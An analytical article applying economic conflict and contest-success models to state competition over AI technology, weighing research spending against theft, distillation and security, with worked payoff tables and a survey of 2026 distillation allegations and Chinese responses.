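# Production versus appropriation models applied to the theft of AI technology

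## What the models describe

Production-versus-appropriation models describe parties who can get richer either by making valuable things (production) or by taking what somebody else has made (appropriation). Many of the models also let the parties spend money on protecting what they already have. Economists built the models to study war, crime and disputed property, and the same reasoning applies to states that compete in artificial intelligence.

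In a simple example with two states, the leading state's laboratories hold the better AI technology. The trailing state lacks it and has a fixed budget of, say, $2 billion. It can spend that money on its own researchers and computing power, on hackers and insiders to steal from the leader, or on a mix of the two. The leading state has a similar problem, since a dollar spent guarding its laboratories can't also go to research.

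A thief can take a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which are enough to run the model, or the know-how behind the training. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence in February 2026 that Chinese AI companies were doing this systematically. Theft also occurs in simulation games where people act out an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) lists the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in all of its games.

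Standard economic theory can't say much about the trailing state's choice between research and theft. *Conflict Success Functions and the Theory of Appropriation Possibilities* (Anderton and Carter, 2012) notes that the theory implicitly treats resources and goods as secure from appropriation. If they were, spending on theft or security would achieve nothing, and both states should put everything into research.

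When states can steal each other's technology, their separate investment problems become a game between them. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) define conflict as interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that are "adversarially combined against one another". In a factory, more machines usually make the workers more productive, but here a dollar spent on security reduces what a dollar spent on theft can achieve. The trailing state therefore has to estimate the leader's security to work out its return on theft, and the leader has to estimate the threat of theft to value its security. Even the return on research depends on the rival, who may steal the result.

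### From Haavelmo to Grossman and Kim

Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people put their efforts either into producing goods or into appropriating goods that others have produced. Garfinkel and Skaperdas write in *Economics of Conflict* (2006) that, to their knowledge, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo was the first to model that choice, in 1954. He used a general equilibrium model, in which total output depended on how much effort everyone diverted to appropriation. He thought the choice mattered for understanding economic development, but hardly anyone followed up on his work.

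Several economists returned to the problem in the 1970s and 1980s, and Jack Hirshleifer of the University of California, Los Angeles, did the most to turn it into a field. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, he complained that economists had studied crime, lawsuits and strikes as separate curiosities, without a common theory of struggle. His 1988 model supplied one with four parts: a budget that each side divides between production and fighting, a function for what production yields, a function for what fighting effort achieves, and a rule that divides the income. In 1991 he added the paradox of power, the finding that the poorer side tends to put a larger share of its resources into appropriation and so narrows the gap.

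Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, showed that parties can avoid open conflict even when they meet only once and nobody enforces property rights. He also showed that, other things equal, the side whose resources are more productive has less power. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguished offensive weapons from fortifications, which only defend, and found conditions under which nobody acquires offensive weapons.

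In the benchmark model, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out in full, two sides each own R units of a resource. Each divides it between "guns" and "butter", all the butter goes into one pot, and the chance of winning the pot depends on the ratio of the two sides' guns. The decisiveness of the contest, m, determines how strongly a lead in guns raises that chance. When the two sides are identical, each spends a fraction m/(m + 1) of its resource on guns. With m = 1 and 100 units each, both put 50 into guns. Together they produce 100 units of butter instead of a possible 200, and each can expect to get 50. If both could bind themselves to buy no guns and share equally, each would get 100. Without such a commitment, either side could seize nearly everything with a few guns if the other had none, so the peaceful outcome doesn't hold in this version.

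The benchmark has two obvious defects when applied to AI theft. First, it assumes that the same guns serve for attack and defence, whereas a hacking unit does little to secure a laboratory. Grossman and Kim address this by distinguishing attack from defence. Second, it assumes that the loser no longer has the butter the winner takes, whereas the owner of a copied AI model still has it.

### Best responses and equilibrium

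A small example with invented numbers illustrates the game theory these models use. The trailing state divides $2 billion between research and theft, and the leading state divides $2 billion between research and security. Each $1 billion a state spends on research earns it 10 points. A successful theft gives the thief 30 points and takes 40 from the owner. If the trailing state spends $1 billion on theft, its probability of success is 90 percent against no security, 50 percent against $1 billion of security and 30 percent against $2 billion. If it spends $2 billion, the probabilities are 100, 70 and 50 percent. With no security and no theft, the leading state has 100 points.

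In each cell the leading state's expected points come first and the trailing state's second.

| Leader's security | Trailing state: all research | Half research, half theft | All theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 20 | 64, 37 | 60, 30 |
| $1 billion | 90, 20 | 70, 25 | 62, 21 |
| $2 billion | 80, 20 | 68, 19 | 60, 15 |

A best response is the choice that serves one side best, given what the other side does. When there is no security, the trailing state's best response is to split its budget, which gives it 37 points. When there is $2 billion of security, it does better to give up theft, which gives it 20 points.

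In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. The table has only one, in which the leader buys $1 billion of security and the trailing state splits its budget. The leader then scores 70 points and the trailing state 25.

The trailing state's split between research and theft is an interior solution because it spends something on both. If the state can vary its spending dollar by dollar, the last dollar spent on theft brings in as much as the last dollar spent on research. Giving up theft altogether is a corner solution. A slightly cheaper hacking tool shifts spending a little at an interior solution, but it may change nothing at a corner solution, where theft begins only once the price falls below some threshold.

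So far, each state has chosen without seeing the other's choice. Game theorists call these simultaneous moves, even if the two decisions fall on different days. In a Stackelberg game, the leader chooses first and the trailing state sees that choice before making its own. If the leader buys no security, the trailing state splits its budget and the leader gets 64. If the leader spends $1 billion on security, the trailing state still splits its budget and the leader gets 70. If the leader spends $2 billion, the trailing state drops theft and the leader gets 80, its best result of the three. In every column of the table, $2 billion of security gives the leader a worse result than $1 billion, so the extra spending helps only because the trailing state sees it and reacts.

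Once the trailing state has given up theft, the leader would gain by quietly dismissing the guards and collecting 100 points. A trailing state that expects this will keep stealing. The leader therefore needs security that outsiders can observe and that it can't easily undo. The modeller has to find out whether real security has these properties before choosing the order of moves.

### What such a model can deliver

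These models give two kinds of results without any data: the direction of an effect and the existence of a threshold. In the benchmark model, a more decisive contest always means more guns and less income for two identical sides, whatever R is. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) finds a threshold in a model where a defender first pays to discover and repair weaknesses, and an attacker then decides whether to attack. If either discovery or repair is cheap enough, the defender does best to invest until attacking is no longer profitable. In a middle range, the defender invests in both and the attacker still attacks, so heavy security spending does not prove deterrence. At one point in this range, the chance of compromise is one in three.

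The location of a threshold is sensitive to the estimates used. If the stolen technology in the table were worth 34 points to the trailing state instead of 30, theft would be slightly worthwhile even against $2 billion of security. The leader could no longer deter it, and its best first move would fall to $1 billion. An error of 13 percent in one number would therefore halve the recommended security budget, and nobody knows the thief's gain to within 13 percent.

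The other inputs are hardly better known. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates of the functions that relate fighting effort to success. *War and Conflict in Economics*, a later review of the field, finds that laboratory and field data often confirm the broader theory's basic implications but also challenge the usual way of modelling conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That could mean that defences held, that few states tried, or that victims noticed nothing or kept quiet, so a modeller can't estimate a success rate from it.

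### How far the models have reached AI

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a model in which one state divides its budget between AI research and theft while another divides its own between research and protection, although the parts of such a model exist separately.

Most AI race models leave theft out or take it as given. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and have no option to steal. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower catches up partly through knowledge that diffuses from the leader. Treating diffusion as a flow makes it easy to ask how many months the leader could pause and stay ahead, but does not show how the follower's spending on theft, or the leader's on security, would change the answer. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) studies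 knowledge that a laboratory chooses to release. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites espionage as a reason why a race might not secure a lasting lead, since even the Manhattan Project leaked, but it argues only that theft is possible and does not model spending on it.

Contest theory has begun to appear in this literature. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), both about races, cite it, and *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) applies it to cybersecurity. In its model, an attacker and a defender both invest in AI, and the probability of a breach depends on both investments. Extra defence can raise the attacker's return on AI because there is more defence to erode, so protection may not always discourage attack. But neither side produces anything, so the model omits the trade-off with research.

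The closest work is on distillation. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) models a provider who wants its outputs to stay useful and an imitator who adapts to whatever the provider does. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) describes its model as the first to analyze distillation using economic theory. In this model, an incumbent sells access to an AI model of fixed quality at a fixed price. A competitor decides how much output to buy for training and what to charge for the resulting model, which by assumption is never as good as the original. If the chance of detection grows with the amount of distillation, a large enough penalty stops distillation entirely, but users lose the benefit of competition.

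Applying that result to states takes some care. The competitor pays the incumbent for every token it copies, so the victim earns something from the theft, as it would not if its weights were stolen. No court can fine a state for stealing from another state the way it can fine a firm. And the incumbent has already finished its research when the game begins, so the model can't show whether the prospect of distillation would have led the incumbent to build less.

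### The modelling decisions

Anyone combining these components into a model of two states has to make the following choices in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. What the thief takes, and what it is worth to each side. Since copying leaves the original in place, the thief's gain (v) and the owner's loss (L) are separate numbers.
2. Which formula, or contest success function, turns theft effort (T) and protection (d) into a probability of theft (q).
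3. How the trailing state divides its budget between research and theft.
4. How much protection the leading state buys, and whether stopping theft altogether is worth the price.
5. How the risk of theft changes the leading state's investment in frontier research.
6. Whether stolen technology replaces the trailing state's own research or is of little use without it.
7. Who moves first, and where research, theft and protection settle once each side responds to the other.
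8. Whether the two states could agree on a sale, a licence or some other transfer that leaves both better off than theft does.
9. What numbers to put in, above all for what a dollar buys an attacker and a defender, and which published claims about AI theft hold up across the plausible range.

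## What is stolen, and what the theft is worth to each side

A thief can steal a model's weights, the research secrets behind it, its outputs, or the designs of the chips it runs on. Each leaves the thief with a different amount of work to do.

Among the kinds of AI technology that can be stolen, model weights leave the thief the least to produce. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes, which makes them hard but not impossible to smuggle out. She points out that the thief would get the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The thief could also modify the model and build on it, but would still need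 chips to run it.

Research secrets are much easier to carry. They include the design of a model, the sequence of training steps and practical tricks. Toner notes that a secret may fit into a single sentence, and researchers often take secrets with them in their heads when they change jobs. But a thief can only use a secret to train a better model, and still has to pay for the training. Stolen training data has the same drawback.

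Toner stresses that nobody can steal a whole model by distillation. A developer can use the outputs of the victim's model to speed up or skip some phases of training, often because they supply data the developer would otherwise have to make or find. The developer still has to do the rest of the training itself and needs continued access to the victim's model.

This affects what the theft probability, q, means. A thief who goes after the weights either gets the file or doesn't, but a distiller usually gets something, so for distillation q is better read as the share of the model's ability that leaks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a laboratory that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for making the company's model, Claude, reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the ones that had worked.

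Toner considers chip designs the most sensitive secrets in AI hardware, but they are of limited use without a factory that can make leading-edge chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs the great majority of those factories. If a state can't get its chips made, the thief's gain (v) from stealing a design could be close to zero, however good the design is.

### How long the gain lasts

A theft mostly saves the thief time, because the thief would probably have caught up eventually. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Chinese models have been about seven months behind US frontier models on average since 2023. With that gap, stealing the best US model on the day of its release would save about seven months, minus the time it takes to get the model running.

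The gap has varied widely around that average. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, tracks it on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A model stolen in January 2025 would therefore have saved the thief much less time than one stolen in 2023.

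The gap may also understate v. If distillation has been helping Chinese companies since 2024, the gap would have been wider without it, and theft is worth more than the observed seven months suggest. SCSP itself warns that benchmark results can't show how much of the Chinese companies' progress is their own and how much comes from distillation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trailing state could build an equivalent model in seven months for $300 million, and that each month gained is worth $100 million. It steals the weights on release day, then spends two months and $50 million getting them to work. This saves $300 million and five months, so v is 300 + 500 − 50, or $750 million. If it steals the same file three months later, it gains only two months, and v is at most $450 million. Security that delays the theft by three months therefore cuts the thief's gain by at least 40 percent.

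Distilled outputs probably lose value fastest, because the victim's next release makes better ones available. SCSP cites a report that the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. A research secret can keep its value longer if the technique also works on later models, though it loses that value to the thief once somebody publishes it. Chip designs may keep their value for years, since chips stay in service that long.

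### Payoffs when the owner keeps the original

Economists call a good non-rival if one party can use it without depriving another of it. A recipe is non-rival, unlike a loaf of bread. AI models and research secrets are also non-rival, so after a theft the leading state can still run its model, sell it and build the next one. This is the main departure from the classic conflict models, in which the victim loses what the other side takes.

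The owner's loss (L) therefore depends on what the thief does with the copy. The thief may, for example, use it to compete with the owner. Michael Kratsios, science and technology adviser to the US president, warned in an April 2026 memo that foreign companies could use distillation to release products that seem comparable on some benchmarks and cost far less (quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals). A Chinese copy of Claude takes few customers from Anthropic if it sells only in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, but it can take many if it sells in the United States.

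Theft can also harm the owner's security. IAPS cites a CSET analysis of more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024, which found that the military was seeking to use AI in its operations, including DeepSeek's models. Anthropic says that its safeguards against misuse don't carry over to a distilled copy. The laboratory bears most of the competitive loss, but the security loss falls on the whole country, so a government should usually assign L a higher value than the laboratory would.

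Let V be what the technology is worth to its owner if nobody steals it, and Y what the thief's own research is worth if it puts its whole budget into research. With d for the owner's spending on protection and T for the thief's spending on theft, the expected payoffs are:

Owner: V − qL − d

Thief: Y + qv − T

The example from the previous section has this form, with V at 100 points, L at 40, v at 30 and Y at 20. Each side loses 10 points for each $1 billion it moves out of research. When both sides split their budgets evenly, q is 50 percent, so the owner gets 100 − 20 − 10 = 70 points and the thief gets 20 + 15 − 10 = 25.

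Y is the value of research with the full budget, so T has to be subtracted. If a modeller has already reduced Y to allow for the money that went to hackers, subtracting T as well would count the cost of theft twice.

Adding the two payoffs gives V + Y + q(v − L) − d − T. When a thief seizes a rival good that both sides value equally, v equals L, so the theft only moves value from one side to the other, and the only waste is d and T. Copying can also create value, if the thief gains more than the owner loses, or destroy it, if the thief gains less. In the example, each successful theft lowers the two states' combined payoff by 10 points.

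Several thieves can also hold copies of the same technology. Anthropic describes a market in which proxy services record their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them to laboratories, and it names the Chinese company SenseTime as a buyer. Six companies could succeed at once, whereas only one side can win the whole prize in a classic contest. The sixth would probably do the owner less harm than the first, because the first would already have brought prices down. Multiplying L by the number of thefts would therefore overstate the damage.

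### What goes wrong if copying is treated as seizure

Existing conflict models usually have only one prize, so the obvious shortcut is to use the full value of the technology, V, for both the thief's gain and the owner's loss. The table shows the results for the same example when v and L are both set to 100 and all else is unchanged.

| | Copying (v = 30, L = 40) | Seizure (v = L = 100) |
|---|---|---|
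| Trailing state's spending on theft | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Leading state's spending on security | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Leading state's expected points | 70 | 30 |
| Trailing state's expected points | 25 | 50 |
| Response to $2 billion of visible security | Theft stops | Theft takes the whole budget |

If theft is modeled as seizure, both states give up research. Against $2 billion of security, a trailing state that spends everything on theft has a 50 percent chance of gaining 100 points, which is worth far more than the 20 points it could earn from research. If theft is modeled as copying, the same gamble yields only 15 points, so the state does better not to steal. Treating copying as seizure therefore makes a thief that the leader can deter look like one it can't, and a government that relied on that model might give up on deterrence that would have worked.

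The seizure model can also understate how much security the owner needs. If the thief could use a stolen model to attack the owner's power grid, the loss might well exceed everything the owner could have earned from the model, making L larger than V.

### The public record

Known thefts of AI technology involve research secrets, training data, chip information and outputs. Toner recounts that in 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and stole information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US laboratories. Toner thinks much of the stolen data could help train advanced models.

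In January 2026 US prosecutors won the conviction of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had systematically copied confidential information while working at Google in 2022 and 2023. Much of it concerned Google's own AI chips. According to Toner, Ding was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. The case shows that an insider can take a great deal before anyone stops him, but a modeller can't infer from it how much China gained.

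The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, and none appears to have become public in the year since. Most of the thefts that US officials and companies alleged during 2026 were distillation.

The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies allege that six companies have extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the companies got around regional restrictions through proxy services known as transfer stations, and saved money by buying premium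 subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of this, but they don't say it gave the orders, which matters for a model in which a single state sets the theft budget.

The table combines the agencies' allegations with counts from Anthropic, which had seen attacks from seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026. An exchange is one request and its answer.

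| Company | Models it allegedly improved with US outputs | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 and K3 | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 |
| MiniMax | M2 | Over 13 million, in an earlier count |
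| StepFun | Step 4 | No figure |

These counts come from the accuser and cover different periods, and SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the earlier ones. They are also a poor measure of v. Some of the traffic wasn't training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models', though they also saved exchanges for training. Most of Z.ai's exchanges in one ten-day period cleaned up material it had already harvested. Anthropic's own experiments also produced large improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so the last hundred million exchanges may have added little.

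The agencies state that distillation brings "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and reduces what a company spends on training a frontier model, but they don't quantify either saving in their summary. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data the company got through distillation. That objection is fair, but it doesn't establish what DeepSeek would have spent without distillation, which is the number a modeller needs for v.

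In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 had come out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the claim as written can't be right for the original R1.

They also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. When US officials made a similar claim in July, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The dates make it very unlikely that Fable 5 explains most of K3's abilities, though two weeks might be enough for some late fine-tuning. According to Anthropic,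 the requests that Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to Opus, another family of Claude models.

The biggest disagreement is over how much distillation contributes. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thinks this is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up, and points to the inventiveness of Chinese researchers. If the agencies are right, v is large and a successful defence would set the trailing state back a long way, whereas on Toner's view it would slow that state only somewhat. The published evidence is too thin to settle this, but Toner's view fits better with the fact that distillation can replace only some phases of training.

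### Replies from China

The companies have replied very little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the advisory (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Alibaba also hadn't answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June, after Anthropic accused it of the largest known attack of this kind (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

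The Chinese government answered the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the commerce ministry said that the claims had no legal basis, that distillation was a neutral method which US companies also used, and that China would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In July the ministry had claimed that many US companies distilled Chinese models. If so, theft runs in both directions, and a model that gives one state only a theft budget and the other only a security budget omits one of those directions.

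### Whether distillation is theft

Nobody in this dispute objects to distillation itself. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as a cost-effective way to transfer skills from one model to another. Toner notes that Google makes its smaller Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. SCSP objects to unauthorized distillation, in which companies use deception or get around access controls to reproduce a competitor's abilities.

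US officials call this stealing. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, described Moonshot's alleged campaign as a "heist". A bill before Congress, quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, treats "model extraction attacks" by certain foreign entities as a threat to national security. The conduct that Anthropic describes is dishonest and includes the use of false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen access keys. Using somebody else's credit card is theft, whether or not taking a model's outputs also counts as theft.

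The AI experts whom Shen quotes reply that a model's outputs aren't copyrighted, so copying them can't be theft of intellectual property. Toner says the three leading US laboratories treated the campaigns as breaches of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. She adds that distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. The experts seem right that copyright gives the laboratories little help, but that doesn't make the fraud lawful or settle whether distillation violates trade-secret law.

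Most of this dispute does not affect the model. A given set of outputs saves the distiller the same amount of time, and the owner loses the same sales, whether a court calls distillation theft, breach of contract or ordinary use, so v and L do not change.

The expected penalty does change. If distillation is illegal, or if the bill leads to sanctions, the thief's payoff becomes Y + qv − T − F, where F is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If distillation is lawful, F is zero and the owner has to rely on its own defences. One defence the agencies recommend is subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, which lowers v directly by making the stolen outputs worth less.

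The owner's payoff also depends on how the distiller pays. If s is the share of theft spending that reaches the owner as revenue, the payoff is V − qL − d + sT. For a paying customer who only breaks the terms of service, s may be close to 1. With stolen cards and keys, it is close to zero, and someone else is charged.

The owner can always refuse to sell. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil its Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models, which the general public can't use. Keeping a model private stops outsiders from distilling it, but the owner gives up the sales, so V falls too, and a hacker can still try to steal the weights. Milder defences are likely to lose some sales as well, though fewer, because, as Toner notes, they are likely to block some legitimate customers by mistake.

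A partial defence may also send the thief elsewhere. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US laboratory's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. One laboratory's q therefore depends partly on what the others spend on protection. A model that treats the leading state as a single owner with a single d leaves this out.

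Whether distillation counts as appropriation or production matters most when measuring how much the trailing state invests in theft, because distillation makes up nearly all of the recent activity on record. If it counts as appropriation, the effort is enormous, with well over 100 million exchanges in three months from one company. The recorded theft shrinks to a few hacks and a convicted insider if distillation is instead treated as a way of buying data, and therefore as production.

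## Choosing how effort turns into successful theft

Both sides' payoffs depend on q, the probability of theft, and every value of q so far has been made up. A contest success function gives q for any amount of theft effort (T) and protection (d). Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) compare it in *Contest functions* to a production function, which gives a factory's output for any number of workers and machines, except that a contest success function gives a probability instead of a definite amount.

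### Four formulas

Most modellers use the ratio form:

q = Tᵐ / (Tᵐ + dᵐ)

Only the ratio of the two efforts matters here, so $20 million against $40 million gives the same q as $2 billion against $4 billion. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that under the ratio form a side that spends nothing loses everything, even to an opponent who spends a dollar. He proposed the logistic form, in which the gap between the two efforts matters:

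q = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − T)))

Here e is about 2.718, and k determines how much each dollar of the gap counts.

Both formulas give 50 percent when the two sides spend the same. The asymmetric form drops that assumption by giving theft effort a weight, θ:

q = θT / (θT + d)

Grossman and Kim used a formula of this type to separate attack from defence. Garfinkel and Skaperdas write the weights as φ and 1 − φ, so θ equals φ/(1 − φ). For example, a φ of 0.75 corresponds to a θ of 3.

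The last form allows a draw, in which neither side wins:

q = θT / (s + θT + d)

*Contest success function with the possibility of a draw* (Blavatskyy, 2010) derives a formula of this kind from axioms. Jia and colleagues suggest treating the constant s as the effort of a third contestant, Nature. In AI theft, s could stand for obstacles that nobody put in place for security, such as the size of the weights file. The owner keeps its technology to itself after either a draw or a win, so the distinction matters only if a win brings something extra, such as catching the thief.

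The table applies each formula to the same efforts. The constants are illustrative: m is 1, k is 0.05 per $1 million, θ is 3 in the asymmetric form and 1 in the draw form, and s is $20 million.

| Form | $20m theft, $40m protection | Both amounts doubled | $20m theft, no protection | No theft effort, $40m protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 33% | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Logistic | 27% | 12% | 73% | 12% |
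| Asymmetric | 60% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Draw | 25% | 29% | 50% | 0% |

Some of the spread in the first column comes from the choice of constants. With k at 0.035, the logistic form would also give 33 percent there. But doubling both amounts would then lower the logistic form's q to 20 percent, while the ratio form's would stay at 33. A formula fitted to one known case can therefore give a badly wrong estimate for the next.

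The 12 percent in the last column, where the thief makes no effort, makes sense only if technology also leaks by itself, for instance when researchers change jobs.

### What m and θ mean

With both parameters in the ratio form, the odds of theft, q/(1 − q), equal (θT/d)ᵐ.

θ is an exchange rate. If it is 3, a dollar of theft effort offsets three dollars of protection, and the owner has to spend $60 million to hold a $20 million thief to even odds. If it is 0.5, $10 million is enough.

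The exponent m determines how strongly a lead in effort affects the chance of success. If the thief's effort, after weighting by θ, is twice the owner's protection, the thief succeeds 59 percent of the time when m is 0.5, 67 percent when m is 1, 80 percent when m is 2 and 97 percent when m is 5. The outcome is almost independent of effort when m is close to zero, while the side with the lead practically always wins when m is very large.

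A high m also makes fighting more attractive. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) finds that fighting levels off as m rises if the contestants have to produce what they fight over, but keeps rising in proportion to m if they fight over a fixed prize. Someone else's finished AI model is closer to a fixed prize, although the thief's budget still limits the fighting.

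Treating θ as a constant is a strong assumption, because a single θ may fit only a narrow range of budgets. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) criticise a common definition of the offence-defence balance for assuming a constant ratio. If $3 million of attack just offsets $1 million of defence, the definition implies that $6 million just offsets $2 million, which need not be true. In *The Adversarial Discount*, the attacker's AI erodes the defence, so the exchange rate between attack and defence changes with the amount spent.

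### Where the formulas come from

One way to derive both formulas is to assume that each side's performance depends on its effort and luck, and that the better performance wins. Under suitable assumptions about the randomness, multiplying effort by luck gives the ratio form, and adding luck to effort gives the logistic form. In both cases, less randomness means a higher m or k.

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, starts from axioms instead. His key axiom is that the result between any two contestants doesn't depend on what a third one does. The ratio form follows if multiplying all efforts by the same number changes no one's chance of winning, and the logistic form follows if adding the same amount to all efforts changes no one's chance. The second condition is hard to believe for AI theft, because it would make a thief who spends $21 million against a defender's $1 million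 no more likely to succeed than one who spends $1,020 million against $1,000 million.

For hacking, the most useful derivation comes from patent races. Jia and colleagues show that the chance of finishing first in such a race can take the ratio or the draw form. The same reasoning applies when a thief and an owner both search for one software flaw. Suppose the thief would need ten months on average to find it and the owner five, and each has a constant chance of finding it from month to month. The thief then finds it first with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 33 percent. If the owner also replaces the whole system at random times, every ten months on average, the probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 25 percent. The last term in the denominator is s, which here measures how quickly the target becomes obsolete.

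### Fitting a formula to AI theft

q is a probability when weights are stolen and a share when a model is distilled. Hirshleifer allows both readings, which give the same expected payoff as long as value is proportional to the share. If a model with a third of the victim's ability is worth much less than a third of v, the modeller has to value the share directly. Since distillation can't transfer a whole model, the formula also needs a ceiling. If at most 40 percent of a model's ability can leak, the 33 percent from the table becomes 13 percent.

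Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited open battlefields and full information, and the logistic form suited conflicts with hiding places and poor information. By that test, the logistic form suits hacking. But a thief who makes no attempt shouldn't get the weights, and the ratio form handles that case better. The asymmetric form with a small s seems the better starting point for the theft of weights, because it gives a thief no chance of success without effort and less than a 100 percent chance against an unguarded target.

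None of the four formulas deals well with a target that has many weak points. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad 2007) studies a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs only one. With enough fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if the defender has the advantage on each one. A laboratory has many fronts, including its cloud accounts, suppliers and employees. A single q based on total protection does not account for the possibility that most of the money went to a front the thief avoids.

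The rule that doubling both budgets changes nothing also fails for software flaws. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. The thief gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the owner missed. If each side's chance of finding a flaw is 1 percent, the thief succeeds about 10 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the thief succeeds 94 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, about 10 percent again. The ratio form would give 50 percent in all three cases. Garfinkel and Dafoe find this rise and fall in their own models of invasions and cyberattacks, where growing investment first helps the attacker exploit gaps and later lets the defender close nearly all of them.

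The favourable end of that curve exists only if the number of flaws is finite, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) states is true of any fixed system. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* bounds the time needed to close them all. If there are 1,000 flaws, each remaining flaw has at least a 5 percent chance of being found per round, and repairs last, the owner can be 99 percent sure of having closed them all within 231 rounds. But AI systems keep changing, and if new features keep adding flaws, the owner may eventually close every flaw without ever having all of them closed at the same time.

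Several thieves may also try at once. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) lists competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might steal model parameters. The usual ratio form for many contestants divides a single prize among them. If three thieves spend $20 million each against $40 million of protection, each wins with probability 20/100, and the chance that one of them wins is 60 percent. But one thief copying the parameters doesn't stop another from copying them too. If each thief faces the owner separately, and their results are independent, each succeeds 33 percent of the time and the chance of at least one theft is 70 percent.

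The logistic form has a worse problem when there are several contestants. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2024) shows that at most one contestant makes any effort unless noise is small. If theft worked that way, at most one of the six companies that US agencies accuse of distillation would have attempted it.

### Repeated attempts

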